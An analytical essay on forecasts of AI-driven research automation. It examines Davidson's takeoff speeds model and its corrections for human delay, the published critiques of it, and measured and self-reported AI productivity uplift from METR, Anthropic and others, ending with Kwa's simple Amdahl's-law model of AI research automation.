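Davidson describes his empirical evidence on bottlenecks as only "weakly-relevant". He was even less sure about equipment. His "wild guess" was that unlimited AI with no additional equipment would raise world output about sixfold and speed up hardware research about a hundredfold. The *Takeoff speeds report* puts the rise in output at about fourfold. He says he made the bottleneck much tighter for the economy than for research because of a thought experiment. He thought billions of copies of the smartest people,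 thinking at a hundred times normal speed, would probably accelerate research greatly but be much less able to supply more goods and services with existing technology.

Better data would only partly solve the problem. Economists can estimate ρ from periods when one kind of work became somewhat cheaper or more plentiful than another. Davidson needs a value that holds when one kind becomes practically unlimited, and a value that fits modest changes may not. Jones and Tonetti have since calibrated a similar model, in which tasks also complement one another, on evidence about automation in the United States over the past 70 years. Their record is longer, but the changes it covers were also gradual.

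Davidson tested how much this uncertainty matters by varying each input between a value that slows takeoff and one that speeds it up, while holding the others fixed. The strength of the human bottleneck in research ranked sixth among the seven inputs he considered most important for takeoff speed. The training requirement ranked first, followed by the size of the gap. The bottleneck probably ranked low because AI takes over the remaining tasks within a few years in his model, so no bottleneck lasts long. If the last tenth of research tasks proved much harder to automate than the rest, people would remain the bottleneck for longer and ρ would matter more.

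### The year allowed for reorganisation

Some human delay enters the model through the definition of "readily", which allows organisations at most a year to adapt their work to AI. For example, an AI system that drafts good contracts, but only for firms that first spend three years reorganising their files, would not meet this standard. A better system that can use the files as they are would meet it, but would take more effective compute to train. The delay therefore raises the compute requirement instead of adding years at the end, and the model has no separate number for it.

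In practice, organisations may take much longer, because regulators object, employees resist or managers put it off. In the *Takeoff speeds report*, Davidson says that his model includes no delay between having enough computing power to automate a task and automating it, and that this is why its thresholds should be interpreted as what AI can readily do. His dates therefore exclude the deployment lag, which is the time between AI being able to do a task and doing it widely. This lag consists of up to a year of necessary reorganisation and any time that organisations wait before or during it.

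### Jobs that are hard to split

Davidson also used the difficulty of reorganising work to estimate the gap between 20% and full automation. Giving a presentation, for example, involves research, planning, writing, checking and speaking. An AI system might write the slides well, but only from a plan in a particular format. If preparing that plan takes a person as long as writing the slides, the AI saves no time until it can do the planning too.

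In the *Takeoff speeds report*, he illustrates the consequence with an example in which there are 100 basic tasks and each job needs 90 of them. AI learns the tasks one at a time in random order, but an employer can use it in a job only once it can do 80 of that job's 90 tasks. For a typical job, that happens when AI has learned about 89 of the 100 tasks, and AI can do the whole job once it has learned nearly all 100. AI's economic use therefore stays near zero for most of the process, and partial and full automation then arrive close together.

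This argument was one of several behind his estimate of the gap. Comparisons between kinds of AI task suggested about 5 OOMs, and comparisons between human brains suggested 2 to 3. He attached no number of OOMs to the difficulty of splitting jobs, but gave it a weight of 4 out of 5 as a reason to expect a smaller gap. His best guess was 4 OOMs, with 1 to 8 plausible. The one-year limit strengthens the argument, because a firm with decades to redesign its jobs could find uses for much weaker AI.

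If the requirement for full automation stays the same, a smaller gap shortens takeoff but makes full automation arrive later. AI needs more training before it can readily do 20% of tasks, so useful AI arrives later and has less time to accelerate research. A forecaster who hears only that hard-to-split jobs make takeoff faster could easily conclude, wrongly, that they also make full automation arrive sooner.

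### What Davidson changed by hand

Davidson ran his model 10,000 times with different inputs, then adjusted the results by eye to allow for what the model leaves out. This gave him his all-things-considered forecast. He described his probabilities as "still massively in flux".

| Percentile | General economy: model | General economy: adjusted | AI research: model | AI research: adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
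| 10th | 0.8 years | 0.3 | 1.6 | 1 |
| 20th | 1.2 | 0.8 | 2.2 | 2 |
| 50th | 2.9 | 3 | 4.3 | 5 |
| 80th | 7.6 | 10 | 9.6 | 12 |
| 90th | 12.5 | 20 | 14.6 | 25 |

All figures are in years, measured from 20% to 100% automation. The AI research columns cover tasks in both software and hardware R&D.

Davidson added about 10% to the probability of a takeoff lasting less than a year, mostly because AI might improve in a sudden jump. But he also made takeoff about 30% longer in general, to account for lags in using AI for research, the time people need to move to other work, and tedious tasks such as gathering data. The 30% included ordinary testing and gradual release, but not an unusually large effort to slow down because of catastrophic risks.

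A 30% extension for human delay would on its own have raised the median for the general economy by 0.9 years, from 2.9 to about 3.8. The possibility of sudden jumps cancelled most of that increase, so the median rose by only 0.1 years.

To check the two changes against his table, we can move ten percentage points of probability to takeoffs of under a year and stretch the rest of the distribution by 30%. For the general economy, this gives a median of about 3.2 years, an 80th percentile of 9 and a 90th of 15. For AI research, it gives about 5, 12 and 18. These are close to Davidson's figures except at the 90th percentile, where he chose 20 years for the general economy and 25 for AI research. He evidently thought the slowest takeoffs could last longer than his general rule implied. Part of the difference may arise because the simulated figures cover only runs that reach full automation by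 2100. Davidson does not say whether his own figures have the same limit.

The adjustment raised the chance of a takeoff longer than ten years from about 15% to 20%, and of one longer than twenty years from about 5% to 10%. This matters little to someone who plans around the most likely case, but much more to someone deciding whether a retraining programme or a new regulator that needs fifteen years to mature is worth starting.

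In correcting the tail, Davidson also assumed that people would adapt quickly if AI improved quickly. If every organisation needed two extra years regardless of how fast AI improved, the 10th percentile would rise from 0.8 to 2.8 years, a far larger proportional increase than at the 90th. A 30% extension, by contrast, adds only about three months to a takeoff of 0.8 years and almost four years to one of 12.5. This assumption is plausible if better AI needs less reorganisation, but less so for delays with a fixed timetable, such as a two-year approval process.

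The tail also reflects more than human delay. Davidson expected deployment lags to be small in AI research, yet he lengthened the 90th percentile for AI research takeoff by about ten years, more than he did for the economy as a whole. Data gathering or general doubt about the model may explain much of that increase, but he did not say how much each cause contributed. The correction applies only to the length of takeoff. Davidson said that lags would also delay full automation, but he gave no corrected date to replace the model's median of 2043.

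### Lags, displaced workers and crowded research

Davidson argues that lags in AI research will be small because laboratories and chip makers can use AI internally. They face fewer rules than businesses that serve the public, and they have no customers who must first learn to trust the system. AI research drives the rest of his model, so lags elsewhere mainly delay the impact date.

AI that readily automated 20% of cognitive tasks could add about $10 trillion a year to world output if every organisation that could profit from it used it. Davidson expected deployment lags to delay the actual gain so much that AI able to disempower humanity might come first. He also thought weaker AI would face longer lags than stronger AI, so most of the economic effect could arrive suddenly at the end.

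Trent Kannegieter challenged several of these assumptions in *Review report of Davidson on takeoff speeds 2023*, which he published with Davidson's encouragement. Two of his five arguments relate most directly to how quickly people adapt and how well they work together. The other three mainly concern training data, AI's ability to reason and a possible war over Taiwan.

Kannegieter disputes the step in which people move to the remaining tasks and double their output there. He points out that displaced workers may need retraining, live far from suitable jobs, face age discrimination or be less productive in a new field. He cites Acemoglu and Restrepo, who found that one more robot per thousand American workers lowered wages by 0.42% and the share of people in work by 0.2 percentage points. He also argues that a firm may replace a good worker with a worse AI system because it is cheaper, in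 which case the AI does not match the worker's output.

Kannegieter suggests that a claimed 2x gain might really be 1.5x. Davidson's formula would give that result if half of the displaced workers' time were wasted. People would then produce 1.5 times as much on each remaining task instead of twice as much, and the range for 50% automation would fall from 2–8x to 1.5–6x.

In a comment on the review, Davidson agreed that his assumptions about economic output were "aggressive and unrealistic", but doubted that they mattered much to the result. He argued that the share of output that people invest in AI matters more than total output. But he said delays would make a big difference if they postponed the point when AI can readily automate about 6% of the economy, because investment accelerates then in his model.

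His reply is stronger for AI research than for the economy. The robot evidence comes from jobs that machines took over, whereas AI may automate parts of a researcher's job and leave the same person to do the rest. A programmer who no longer writes routine code doesn't have to move to another city or learn a new profession. If AI replaced whole research jobs, Kannegieter's objection would apply to AI research too.

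Kannegieter also argues that extra researchers speed up progress much less than Davidson assumes, because rival companies and countries often duplicate each other's work. Davidson raises research effort to the power 0.7, so twice as many researchers make progress about 1.6 times as fast. Kannegieter cites work by Tamay Besiroglu on machine learning, which implies that a field with 10 researchers would need another 2,060 to double its impact, an exponent of about 0.13. Lowering Davidson's exponent to 0.1 moved the predicted date of full automation from 2040 to 2045 with the model's best-guess settings.

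The forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo repeated the test and found a delay of only two years with the model's aggressive settings and three with his own. He also questioned whether the penalty should apply when AI helps existing researchers work faster, since that adds no people to crowd the field. Davidson added that hiring in a growing field raises salaries and lowers the average quality of recruits, which makes extra spending look less productive. Copies of an AI system would not have that problem. If crowding is severe, he argued, AI will gain even more from running a few copies very fast instead of many at normal speed. The penalty would then slow progress while people do most of the research, but it would make the acceleration sharper once AI does most of it.

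### How the 2023 inputs have aged

Davidson's growth rates now look too low. He expected software efficiency to double about every 2.2 years (0.14 OOMs a year) once investors recognised AI's potential. Even the low end of Epoch AI's early-2026 range, a doubling every year, is more than twice as fast. He expected total effective compute to grow by about 0.7 OOMs a year at first and 0.4 later. Epoch AI finds that training compute grows by 0.7 OOMs a year before counting any gain from better algorithms.

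In mid-2022, the largest training run used about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Four years of growth at Davidson's faster rate would bring effective compute to about 2 × 10²⁷ FLOP. The growth rate in Astral Codex Ten's retrospective gives about 4 × 10²⁸, and Epoch AI's two current estimates together give about 2 × 10³¹, which is less than one order of magnitude below Davidson's threshold for 20% automation. The last two figures are far apart because researchers still disagree about software progress, but both are well above Davidson's projection.

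Nobody appears to have published a run of the full model with 2026 inputs. The closest substitute is a test that Davidson ran in 2023 for readers who thought his training requirement was too high. He lowered the median requirement from about 10³⁶ to 10³¹ FLOP and left his growth rates unchanged. The median date for full automation moved from 2043 to late 2033. For the general economy, the median takeoff shortened from 2.9 to 1.7 years and the 90th percentile from 12.5 to 6.1 years. For AI research, the median shortened from 4.3 to 3.7 years and the 90th percentile from 14.6 to 9.1 years. In the test, full automation had a 10% chance of happening by 2027. Ruling out those early outcomes, now that 2026 is almost over, would move the test's median date about a year later.

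In this test, Davidson's 30% extension would add about six months to the median takeoff and just under two years to the 90th percentile. Both additions are about half as large as in his main forecast. The year he allows for reorganisation would not shrink with the takeoff. If takeoff lasted 1.7 years, organisations that needed the full year would still be adapting to the automation of the first fifth of tasks when AI was more than halfway to being able to do the rest.

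## Measuring the drag of supervision and review on software and research work

In 2023, Davidson had little evidence of how much AI speeds up research while people still do part of the work. Researchers have since timed programmers with and without AI, and AI companies have surveyed their own staff. The usual measure is uplift, the ratio of people's working speed with AI to their speed without it. Estimates for 2025 and 2026 range from 0.84x, a slowdown, to about 4x. They cover different people, tasks and AI models, and some are for coding while others are for research as a whole.

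### A trial in which AI slowed developers down

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush et al., 2025) describes a randomised trial that METR ran with 16 programmers. All of them worked on mature projects that they knew well, having contributed for five years on average. The projects averaged more than a million lines of code. The programmers listed 246 real tasks, such as fixing bugs and adding features, which took about two hours each. A random draw then decided whether they could use AI for each task. Because they had defined the tasks beforehand, they could not seem more productive by writing longer code or splitting their work into smaller pieces. Most used the code editor Cursor with two of Anthropic's models, Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet.

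Tasks took 19% longer when developers could use AI, an uplift of 0.84x. The confidence interval runs from 2% to 39% longer. Before starting, the developers expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had saved them 20%. Economics experts predicted a 39% cut, and machine learning experts predicted 38%.

The developers' forecasts of how long each task would take correlated fairly well with the actual times, at about 0.6, but they misjudged the effect of AI. Some said that working with AI took less effort, which may have made the time seem shorter.

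Becker and colleagues also labelled 143 hours of screen recordings to see how developers spent their time. With AI, developers spent less of their time writing code and looking up information, and more of it writing prompts, waiting for the AI and reviewing its output. They spent about 9% of their time reviewing and cleaning up AI output and 4% waiting. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions. Three-quarters said they read every line of AI-written code, and all of them said they had to modify it. One developer spent at least an hour trying to solve a problem with AI, then discarded the result and did the work by hand.

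Review and waiting explain only part of the slowdown. If the recordings are typical, removing both would cut the time per task from 119% of the time without AI to about 104%, so AI would still not have saved the developers time. Prompting and failed attempts probably account for much of the rest. Becker and colleagues found evidence for several causes, including developers' overconfidence in AI, its unreliability and its lack of unwritten knowledge about the projects. AI also slowed developers more on the kinds of task they knew best.

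The result therefore applies to a setting where AI had unusually little to add. The sample was small, and developers reported their own working times and chose which tasks to submit. In *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study*, one participant described leaving out work that seemed too important or daunting to risk doing without AI, as well as large, open-ended projects where AI might have helped more.

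In the trial, Becker and colleagues counted the time developers spent on their own tasks, including changes that reviewers requested, but not the reviewers' time. If AI-written code took colleagues longer to check, the 19% slowdown does not include that extra time. Developers spent similar amounts of time on changes after review in both conditions, which suggests that the code they submitted was of similar quality.

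### The work that developers withheld

METR (2026) began a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools, ten of the original developers and 47 new ones, who together supplied more than 800 tasks. The returning developers took 18% less time with AI and the new developers took 4% less, equal to uplifts of about 1.2x and 1.04x. Neither result rules out a slowdown, because the confidence intervals run from 38% less time to 9% more for the returning developers and from 15% less to 9% more for the new developers.

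METR considers these figures unreliable and probably too low. Many developers no longer wanted to do half their work without AI, so some of the keenest AI users did not take part. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably deterred others. Among those who took part, 30% to 50% said they had withheld some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI. One avoided submitting tasks that would take two hours with AI and twenty without. Some were less likely to finish a task if they were randomly assigned to do it without AI. Those who ran several AI agents at once found it hard to say how long any one task had taken.

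A rough calculation shows how much the withheld tasks could lower the measured uplift. Suppose they would have filled a third of a new recruit's working hours without AI, and AI makes that work five times faster. Combined with the 4% saving on everything else, the recruit's true uplift would be about 1.4x. Even if AI did the withheld third instantly, the uplift would be less than 1.6x. METR thinks only a minority of tasks are missing, so the missing tasks alone are unlikely to turn 1.04x into 2x. This limit does not apply to developers who refused to take part, because the trial has no data on them.

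*Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026) reanalysed the data to look for selection effects. The speedup was about 6% overall but varied from 5% to 25% with the kind of task and developer. Assumptions that deliberately favoured AI raised the overall estimate to about 20%.

### What people report about themselves

Surveys reach people who would refuse to work without AI, but they depend on the kind of judgement that developers in the first trial got wrong. The answers also depend on whether the question asks about speed or value. For example, a researcher might use AI to spend an hour building an interactive display that would otherwise take a week. The work would go forty times faster, but if the display was never worth a week of the researcher's time, the project would gain much less than a week's work.

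METR (2026) tried to separate speed from value in a survey of 349 technical workers between February and April 2026. The median respondent reported working 3x as fast with AI. Three different questions about how much more value they produced gave medians of 1.4x to 2x. Respondents put the value gain at 1.3x for March 2025, when the first trial was measuring a slowdown in a different group of people.

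Seven respondents gave at least two value estimates of 10x or more. METR could examine public work by two of them and concluded that both had overstated their gains. METR's staff gave the lowest estimates of any group, possibly because they knew about the earlier trial. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed responded, so people with strong views about AI may be overrepresented.

The highest of the prominent estimates comes from Anthropic, which surveyed technical staff for the April 2026 system card of its model Claude Mythos Preview. They reported a geometric mean uplift of about 4x compared with having no AI. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June, adds that 130 people from its research teams took part. Anthropic asked them how much more they produced on the kinds of projects they would have worked on anyway, which should exclude some low-value extra work. It still expects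 the true figure to be somewhat lower, partly because many respondents may not have thought carefully about the question.

Todd reports in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that a February survey about an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, produced a median of 2x and a mean of 2.5x. The survey had only 16 respondents, whose answers ranged from 1.3x to 8x. Todd considers the increase to 4x rapid but doubts the absolute figures, because the surveys were informal and over-represented the heaviest users of AI.

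The first trial gives a rough idea of how far to discount such reports. Its developers reported an uplift of 1.25x, but the measured uplift was 0.84x, so they overstated it by about half. The same correction would reduce Anthropic's 4x to 2.7x and the 3x speed gain in METR's survey to 2x. But there is no evidence that people with more practice and better models overstate their gains by the same proportion.

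### From faster staff to faster AI progress

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, questioned Anthropic's figure in Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* (2026). He defines uplift as how much faster everyone at the company would have to work without AI, in meetings and thinking as well as coding, for the company to be equally well off. By this definition, he estimated with low confidence that uplift was about 1.55x for all labour and 1.75x for research engineering. Other forecasters have used his private estimate of 1.7x for AI research labour as a whole.

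Whether 1.55x or 4x is closer to the truth matters a lot for timeline forecasts. If Greenblatt believed the 4x figure, he would cut his median wait for an Automated Coder (AC), an AI that a leading AI company would choose to keep over its human programmers, from four years to 1.3 years. He would do so mostly because he would conclude that AI was already closer to that milestone than he had thought, and less because he would expect faster progress.

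Greenblatt's formula for converting uplift into faster progress has two steps. Research on algorithms needs computing power for experiments as well as labour, so he raises uplift to the power 0.55. He then assumes that algorithms produce two-thirds of AI progress and larger training runs the other third, which faster staff do not affect:

speed of AI progress = ⅔ × uplift^0.55 + ⅓

An uplift of 4x would make AI progress about 1.75x as fast, and 1.55x would make it about 1.2x as fast. Greenblatt also considers exponents from 0.3 to 0.7 somewhat plausible, which would put the speedup from a 4x uplift between 1.3x and 2.1x. Much of the gap between uplift and speedup comes from limited computing power, so a forecaster should not count all of it as human delay.

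Anthropic also concluded that its staff's 4x uplift had not doubled the pace of AI progress, and estimated that doubling it would take an uplift roughly ten times larger. Greenblatt was sceptical because, by his own formula, an uplift of about 5.3x would be enough. If progress rises as a fixed power of uplift, Anthropic's estimate implies that a 4x uplift makes progress about 1.3x as fast. Anthropic and Greenblatt therefore disagree greatly about uplift but much less about the current pace of progress.

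The relationship implied by Anthropic's estimate and Greenblatt's formula give more divergent results for the future. At an uplift of 10x, progress would be 1.5x as fast under the first and 2.7x as fast under the second. A gap that would take six years to close without AI's help would then take about four years under Anthropic's estimate and a little over two under Greenblatt's formula. A forecaster who extends recent growth rates should apply only the additional speedup, because those rates already include some help from AI.

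Anthropic had other reasons for its conclusion. Staff said in interviews that they had made the main advances behind Mythos Preview without much help from AI. Early reports that the model had made major research contributions of its own also turned out to be overstated, in some cases because it had carried out an approach that a person had specified. Anthropic later judged that Claude Opus 5 had not crossed its threshold for dramatic acceleration either.

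METR researcher Kwa (2026) estimated uplift from the amount of code Anthropic's staff produce, though not all of his colleagues agree with him. In the second quarter of 2026, staff merged eight times as much code per day as in the years before AI agents. Kwa assumes that researchers used to spend half their time coding and that AI does not speed up the other half. Under these assumptions, uplift in a standard economic model is the square root of 8, or about 2.8x.

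The extra code written with AI may be less useful than the code researchers wrote before. If AI speeds up routine code more than important code, Kwa's estimate falls to between 2.3x and 2.7x. AI may also use more lines to do the same job. In METR's first trial, developers wrote perhaps 1.8 times as many lines on tasks where they could use AI, though this figure is very uncertain. Correcting for both effects lowers the estimate to between 1.8x and 2.1x. Kwa's central estimate of 2.5x could still be too high if researchers write code that does little for their research because writing it has become easy and enjoyable.

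Kwa's calculation also provides some evidence on ρ, the substitution parameter in Davidson's model. If extra code could not substitute at all for human work other than coding, researchers could at most double that other work by moving all their time to it, and would have use for only twice as much code. An eightfold increase in code therefore suggests some substitution. Kwa considers a ρ below about −1 unlikely, because researchers would then have to code more than 23 times as fast and spend less than 17% of their time coding. Davidson's value of −0.5 fits this argument, since it implies that researchers code about 13 times as fast and spend 30% of their time coding. The argument weakens if much of the new code has little value.

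| Evidence | Period | Uplift | What it measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Becker and colleagues, trial | Early 2025 | 0.84x | Time per task |
| METR, second trial | From August 2025 | 1.04x to 1.2x | Time per task |
| METR, survey | Early 2026 | 3x | Self-reported speed |
| METR, survey | Early 2026 | 1.4x to 2x | Self-reported value |
| Anthropic, survey | March 2026 | 4x | Self-reported output |
| Redwood Research, Greenblatt | April 2026 | 1.55x | Judgement, all labour |
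| Kwa | Mid-2026 | 2.5x | Inference from code volume |

Better models explain some of the difference between the early and late figures. In Redwood Research's *My picture of the present in AI* (2026), Greenblatt estimated that the engineering speedup at OpenAI and Anthropic rose from 1.4x to 1.6x in the first three months of 2026. The tasks also differ. AI researchers often run experiments in small, self-contained projects, where unreliable code does less harm than in a mature project that many people depend on. A forecaster of AI research should therefore expect a higher uplift than METR's trials measured, but has good reason to discount the surveys. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* assumes an uplift of between 1.33x and 2x for January 2026, based on educated guesses.

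### How much AI-written code passes review

Automated tests check whether code works, but a project's maintainers also have to understand the code and build on it. METR (2026) measured the difference between passing tests and meeting maintainers' standards using SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software problems. Four maintainers of three projects in the benchmark reviewed 296 AI-written changes and 47 human-written changes that the projects had already accepted, without knowing whether a person or an AI had written each one.

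The maintainers approved only 68% of the human-written changes, so METR scaled the AI results to that baseline. After this adjustment, the maintainers would still have rejected about half of the AI-written changes that passed the tests. Some rejected changes had poor style or ignored the project's standards. Others broke another part of the program or did not fix the problem.

Each model had one attempt and no chance to respond to feedback, which human developers normally get. METR therefore does not treat the result as a limit on what AI can do. The models dated from mid-2024 to late 2025, and newer ones may do better. Many Anthropic staff thought Claude's code was worse than human code in late 2025 but about as good by mid-2026. METR also found weak evidence that maintainers' approval rates were rising more slowly than test scores, but the difference was no longer statistically significant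 when METR included only the best models of their time.

Forecasters who use test scores to predict when programming will be automated will set the date too early if maintainers still have to repair or reject much of the code. They can account for the repair time by assuming either a higher capability requirement or slower research, but not both.

Checking can also take several rounds. In an example from Anthropic's system card, an employee asked Mythos Preview to write a technical tutorial and found four factual errors. More turned up even after two explicit requests to check the facts. The model could correct an error once someone pointed it out, but the employee had to know enough to notice it.

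### Where queues form

Suppose a software change takes ten hours of work: two to decide what to build, six to write it and two for a colleague to review it. If AI makes the writing ten times as fast, that step takes 36 minutes and the whole change takes 4.6 hours, an uplift of about 2.2x. Instant writing would raise the uplift to only 2.5x, because the other four hours remain. If writing were ten times as fast but the code were harder to follow, so that review took four hours, the uplift would be 1.5x.

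These figures apply when people can move freely between writing and reviewing. Suppose instead that the team has one reviewer, who can check 20 changes in a 40-hour week, and that its programmers used to submit 15 changes a week. If they now submit 33, the backlog grows by 13 changes every week, and the team completes only a third more than before. The programmers would be right that they produce more than twice as much, but most of the gain is waiting for review. The team could recover much of it by training some of the programmers to review.

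By May 2026, Claude had written more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged. Human review had become a bottleneck, and staff had far more ideas for projects and tools than the company could pursue. Claude now also checks every proposed change. In a retrospective test, these checks would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past failures of claude.ai. Automated review can therefore take over some of the checking, so a forecaster who assumes that review time will stay fixed may overestimate the delay.

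A similar queue has formed in computer security. In its first weeks of use, Mythos Preview found more than ten thousand serious flaws in important software, and Anthropic reported that patching had replaced discovery as the bottleneck. A forecaster who measured progress by the number of flaws found would overstate how much safer the software had become.

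## METR's simple model: people as the limit on automated research

An uplift figure measures how much AI helps at one moment. To get a date from it, a forecaster also has to estimate how quickly AI will take over the work people still do, and how much that will speed up research. In February 2026, METR researcher Thomas Kwa published a model that does this with eight parameters. It simplifies a 33-parameter model from the AI Futures Project, a group of forecasters.

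In Kwa's model, people do only the tasks that AI cannot do, and their pace limits the research. AI never limits the pace of the tasks it has taken over, and a surplus on one task never makes up for a shortage on another. AI never automates the research completely, however capable it becomes. Kwa deliberately chose these cautious assumptions, so the equations account for human delay directly rather than through a later correction.

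### Amdahl's law

Computer scientists use Amdahl's law to work out how much faster a program runs when only part of it speeds up. If a share f of the work becomes almost instant, the rest still takes 1 − f of the original time, so

speed-up = 1 ÷ (1 − f)

This is also the minimum speed-up in Davidson's model. If AI automates 90 hours of a 100-hour research project, the project goes ten times as fast. Automating 99 hours instead of 98 doubles the speed-up from 50x to 100x, because it halves the remaining human work.

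*Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* (Jones, 2025) describes the same law as a weighted harmonic mean, which corresponds to a ρ of −1 in Davidson's notation, while Kwa uses it to represent no substitution at all. Both are right because they average different quantities. The harmonic mean applies to the speeds of the parts when the amount of each kind of work is fixed. If a laboratory can also use AI to do more of the automated tasks, and the extra output helps a little, a ρ of −1 gives a higher limit of 1 ÷ (1 − f)².

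### The equations

Kwa combines Amdahl's law with a standard economic model of research. Three equations describe it, here with the third rearranged:

research output: R = (L ÷ (1 − f))^α × C^ζ

yearly gain in software efficiency: dS/dt = R × S^(1 − β)

automated share: f = 1 ÷ (1 + (E ÷ (C × S))^v)

L is the number of human researchers and C is the amount of computing power. S is software efficiency, so C × S is the effective compute of the best AI. E is the effective compute at which AI can do half of all research tasks. The exponents α and ζ set how much research output rises with labour and with compute, and β sets how much harder each improvement makes the next one. The parameter v sets how quickly automation increases with capability.

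In the first equation, automation lets the same staff concentrate on fewer tasks, so each remaining task gets 1 ÷ (1 − f) times as much labour, where f is the automated share of tasks. In the third, f follows an S-shaped curve that approaches but never reaches 100%. Kwa puts 1/v between 1.5 and 4.2, so effective compute must grow 4.5-fold to 67-fold to raise f from 50% to 73%.

He assumes that software efficiency was growing fivefold a year in January 2026, half of Epoch AI's best guess. Staff double every year until 2029 and then grow by 10% a year. Compute grows 2.6-fold a year until 2029 and more slowly afterwards. The exponents α and ζ sum to between 0.8 and 1, labour accounts for 12% to 35% of that sum, and β is between 0.3 and 1.

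### From uplift to an automated share

Nobody has a complete list of AI research tasks, so nobody can count how many of them AI does. Kwa infers the share from uplift by turning Amdahl's law round:

f = 1 − 1 ÷ uplift

His January 2026 range of 25% to 50% corresponds to an uplift of 1.33x to 2x. The table applies the formula to other estimates. The last column shows how much further effective compute would have to grow before AI automated 99% of research, using the midpoint of Kwa's range for 1/v.

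| Estimate | Uplift | Automated share | Growth still needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR, second trial, returning developers | 1.2x | 17% | 7.7 OOMs |
| Low end of Kwa's range | 1.33x | 25% | 7.0 OOMs |
| Greenblatt, all labour | 1.55x | 35% | 6.4 OOMs |
| METR, survey, and high end of Kwa's range | 2x | 50% | 5.7 OOMs |
| Kwa, from code volume | 2.5x | 60% | 5.2 OOMs |
| Anthropic, survey | 4x | 75% | 4.3 OOMs |

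At the growth rates Kwa assumes for early 2026, about 1.1 OOMs a year, the top and bottom rows of the table are three years apart. The table can't include the slowdown from METR's first trial, because an uplift of 0.84x would make the automated share negative.

The conversion holds only if AI is much faster than people at the tasks it does. Suppose AI makes two-thirds of a researcher's tasks four times as fast and does not speed up the rest. The researcher then works twice as fast overall, and the formula gives the automated share of work as half instead of two-thirds. Substitution between tasks has the opposite effect, making the formula overstate the automated share. With a ρ of −0.5 and unlimited AI labour, automating only 21% of tasks would double output.

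### What substitution could add

Kwa's assumption of no substitution matters more as automation advances. In the next table, the columns for unlimited AI labour use Davidson's formula and give upper limits, not forecasts. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) derives the same limits and adds that research capacity can never exceed the total labour that people and AI supply.

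To show the effect, the remaining columns use a figure from OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026). By mid-August, agents in the company's research organisation were running for 3.1 eight-hour days per day of human work. The calculation treats an agent's day as equal to a researcher's, which OpenAI does not claim.

| Substitution | 50% automated, unlimited AI | 50%, 3.1 AI days per human day | 90% automated, unlimited AI | 90%, 3.1 AI days per human day |
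|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (Kwa) | 2x | 2x | 10x | 4.1x |
| ρ = −2 | 2.8x | 2.7x | 32x | 4.1x |
| ρ = −1 | 4x | 3.0x | 100x | 4.1x |
| ρ = −0.5 (Davidson) | 8x | 3.3x | 1,000x | 4.1x |

At 90% automation, the choice of ρ changes the speed-up by a factor of 100 if AI labour is unlimited, but makes no difference with 3.1 AI workers per person, because AI labour runs out first. Kwa's assumption that AI never limits the work it has taken over is therefore not always conservative. A tenfold speed-up at 90% automation needs AI labour equivalent to nine researchers per person, and a hundredfold speed-up at 99% needs 99. But the supply of AI labour is growing quickly. Until June 2026, OpenAI's agents ran for fewer hours in total than its researchers worked.

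Jones cites his earlier work with Mohammad Ahmadpoor, which estimated ρ for hundreds of scientific and technological fields and found it below zero in all of them and about −1 in the median field. However, that work compared teams with different people, not different machines. Jones also points out that computers can now do in a minute a regression that would take him a lifetime by hand, yet economics has not advanced at nearly that rate. Tadepalli's central value, which he takes from an Epoch AI model of automation, is equivalent to a ρ of about −0.64, and his range extends down to no substitution. Most of this evidence makes Kwa's assumption look too strict, as does Kwa's later analysis of Anthropic's code.

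### The date and what moves it

The model's median date for 99% automation of AI research is in 2032. Kwa gives late 2032 in his summary and mid-2032 further down. He advises against putting much weight on the exact date, since he spent only about 15 hours on the project. In most simulations, research output by 2035 is 300 to 3,000 times its starting level.

Solving the equations with the midpoint of every range gives a similar answer. AI automates half of research by mid-2026, 90% by early 2029, 95% by spring 2030 and 99% by early 2033.

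In Kwa's sensitivity analysis, which varied one parameter at a time, the pace of automation (v) and the difficulty of further improvement (β) had the largest effects. The pace matters because it scales the entire increase in effective compute that AI needs. From a starting share of 37.5%, AI needs 3.3 OOMs more effective compute to reach 99% if 1/v is 1.5, but 9.3 OOMs if 1/v is 4.2.

Growth in staff and compute alone initially raises research output about 2.2-fold a year. A fivefold gain in software efficiency makes the next one 1.6 times as hard if β is 0.3, and five times as hard if β is 1. Software progress therefore speeds up when β is 0.3 and slows down when β is 1. According to Kwa, a β of 0.9 still gives a date of 2034, and the date moves past 2036 only if β and 1/v are both high.

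There is little evidence on v, and it is mixed. Respondents to METR's survey estimated that AI multiplied the value of their work by 1.3 in March 2025 and by 2 in March 2026, and they expected 2.5 in March 2027. By Amdahl's law, the automated share of their work would rise from 23% to 50% in the first year and to only 60% in the second. If effective compute grows at Kwa's rates, the first rise implies a 1/v of about 2.1, well within his range. The second implies 6.3, which would mean slower automation than he considered.

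Tadepalli's calibration implies far faster automation. It starts from METR's time horizon, which is the length of task, measured in human working time, that AI completes half the time. Tadepalli compares this with how long people take on 96 benchmark tasks, and estimates that each doubling of the horizon automates about 60% of the remaining human work. Since 2023 the horizon has doubled every 131 days, so the human share of the work would shrink about twelvefold a year. From Kwa's starting point, AI would have automated 82% of research by mid-2026, an uplift of nearly 6x, which is higher than any of the estimates for that period. The benchmark's designers needed tasks they could time and score, which probably left out much of the long, ill-defined work that people still do.

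### Why labour's share matters so little

Kwa found that the date depends little on how much research relies on labour and how much on compute, because both grow quickly and at similar rates. In the midpoint calculation, compute grows 2.6-fold a year and the labour on each remaining task grows about threefold, as staff numbers double and automation frees people from other work.

But labour's share does determine how much a human bottleneck can delay automation. At the midpoint, α is about 0.21, so ten times as much labour raises research output only 1.6-fold. If people held back every gain, so that automation never sped up research, 99% automation would arrive only about nine months later, with growth in staff and compute driving almost all the progress.

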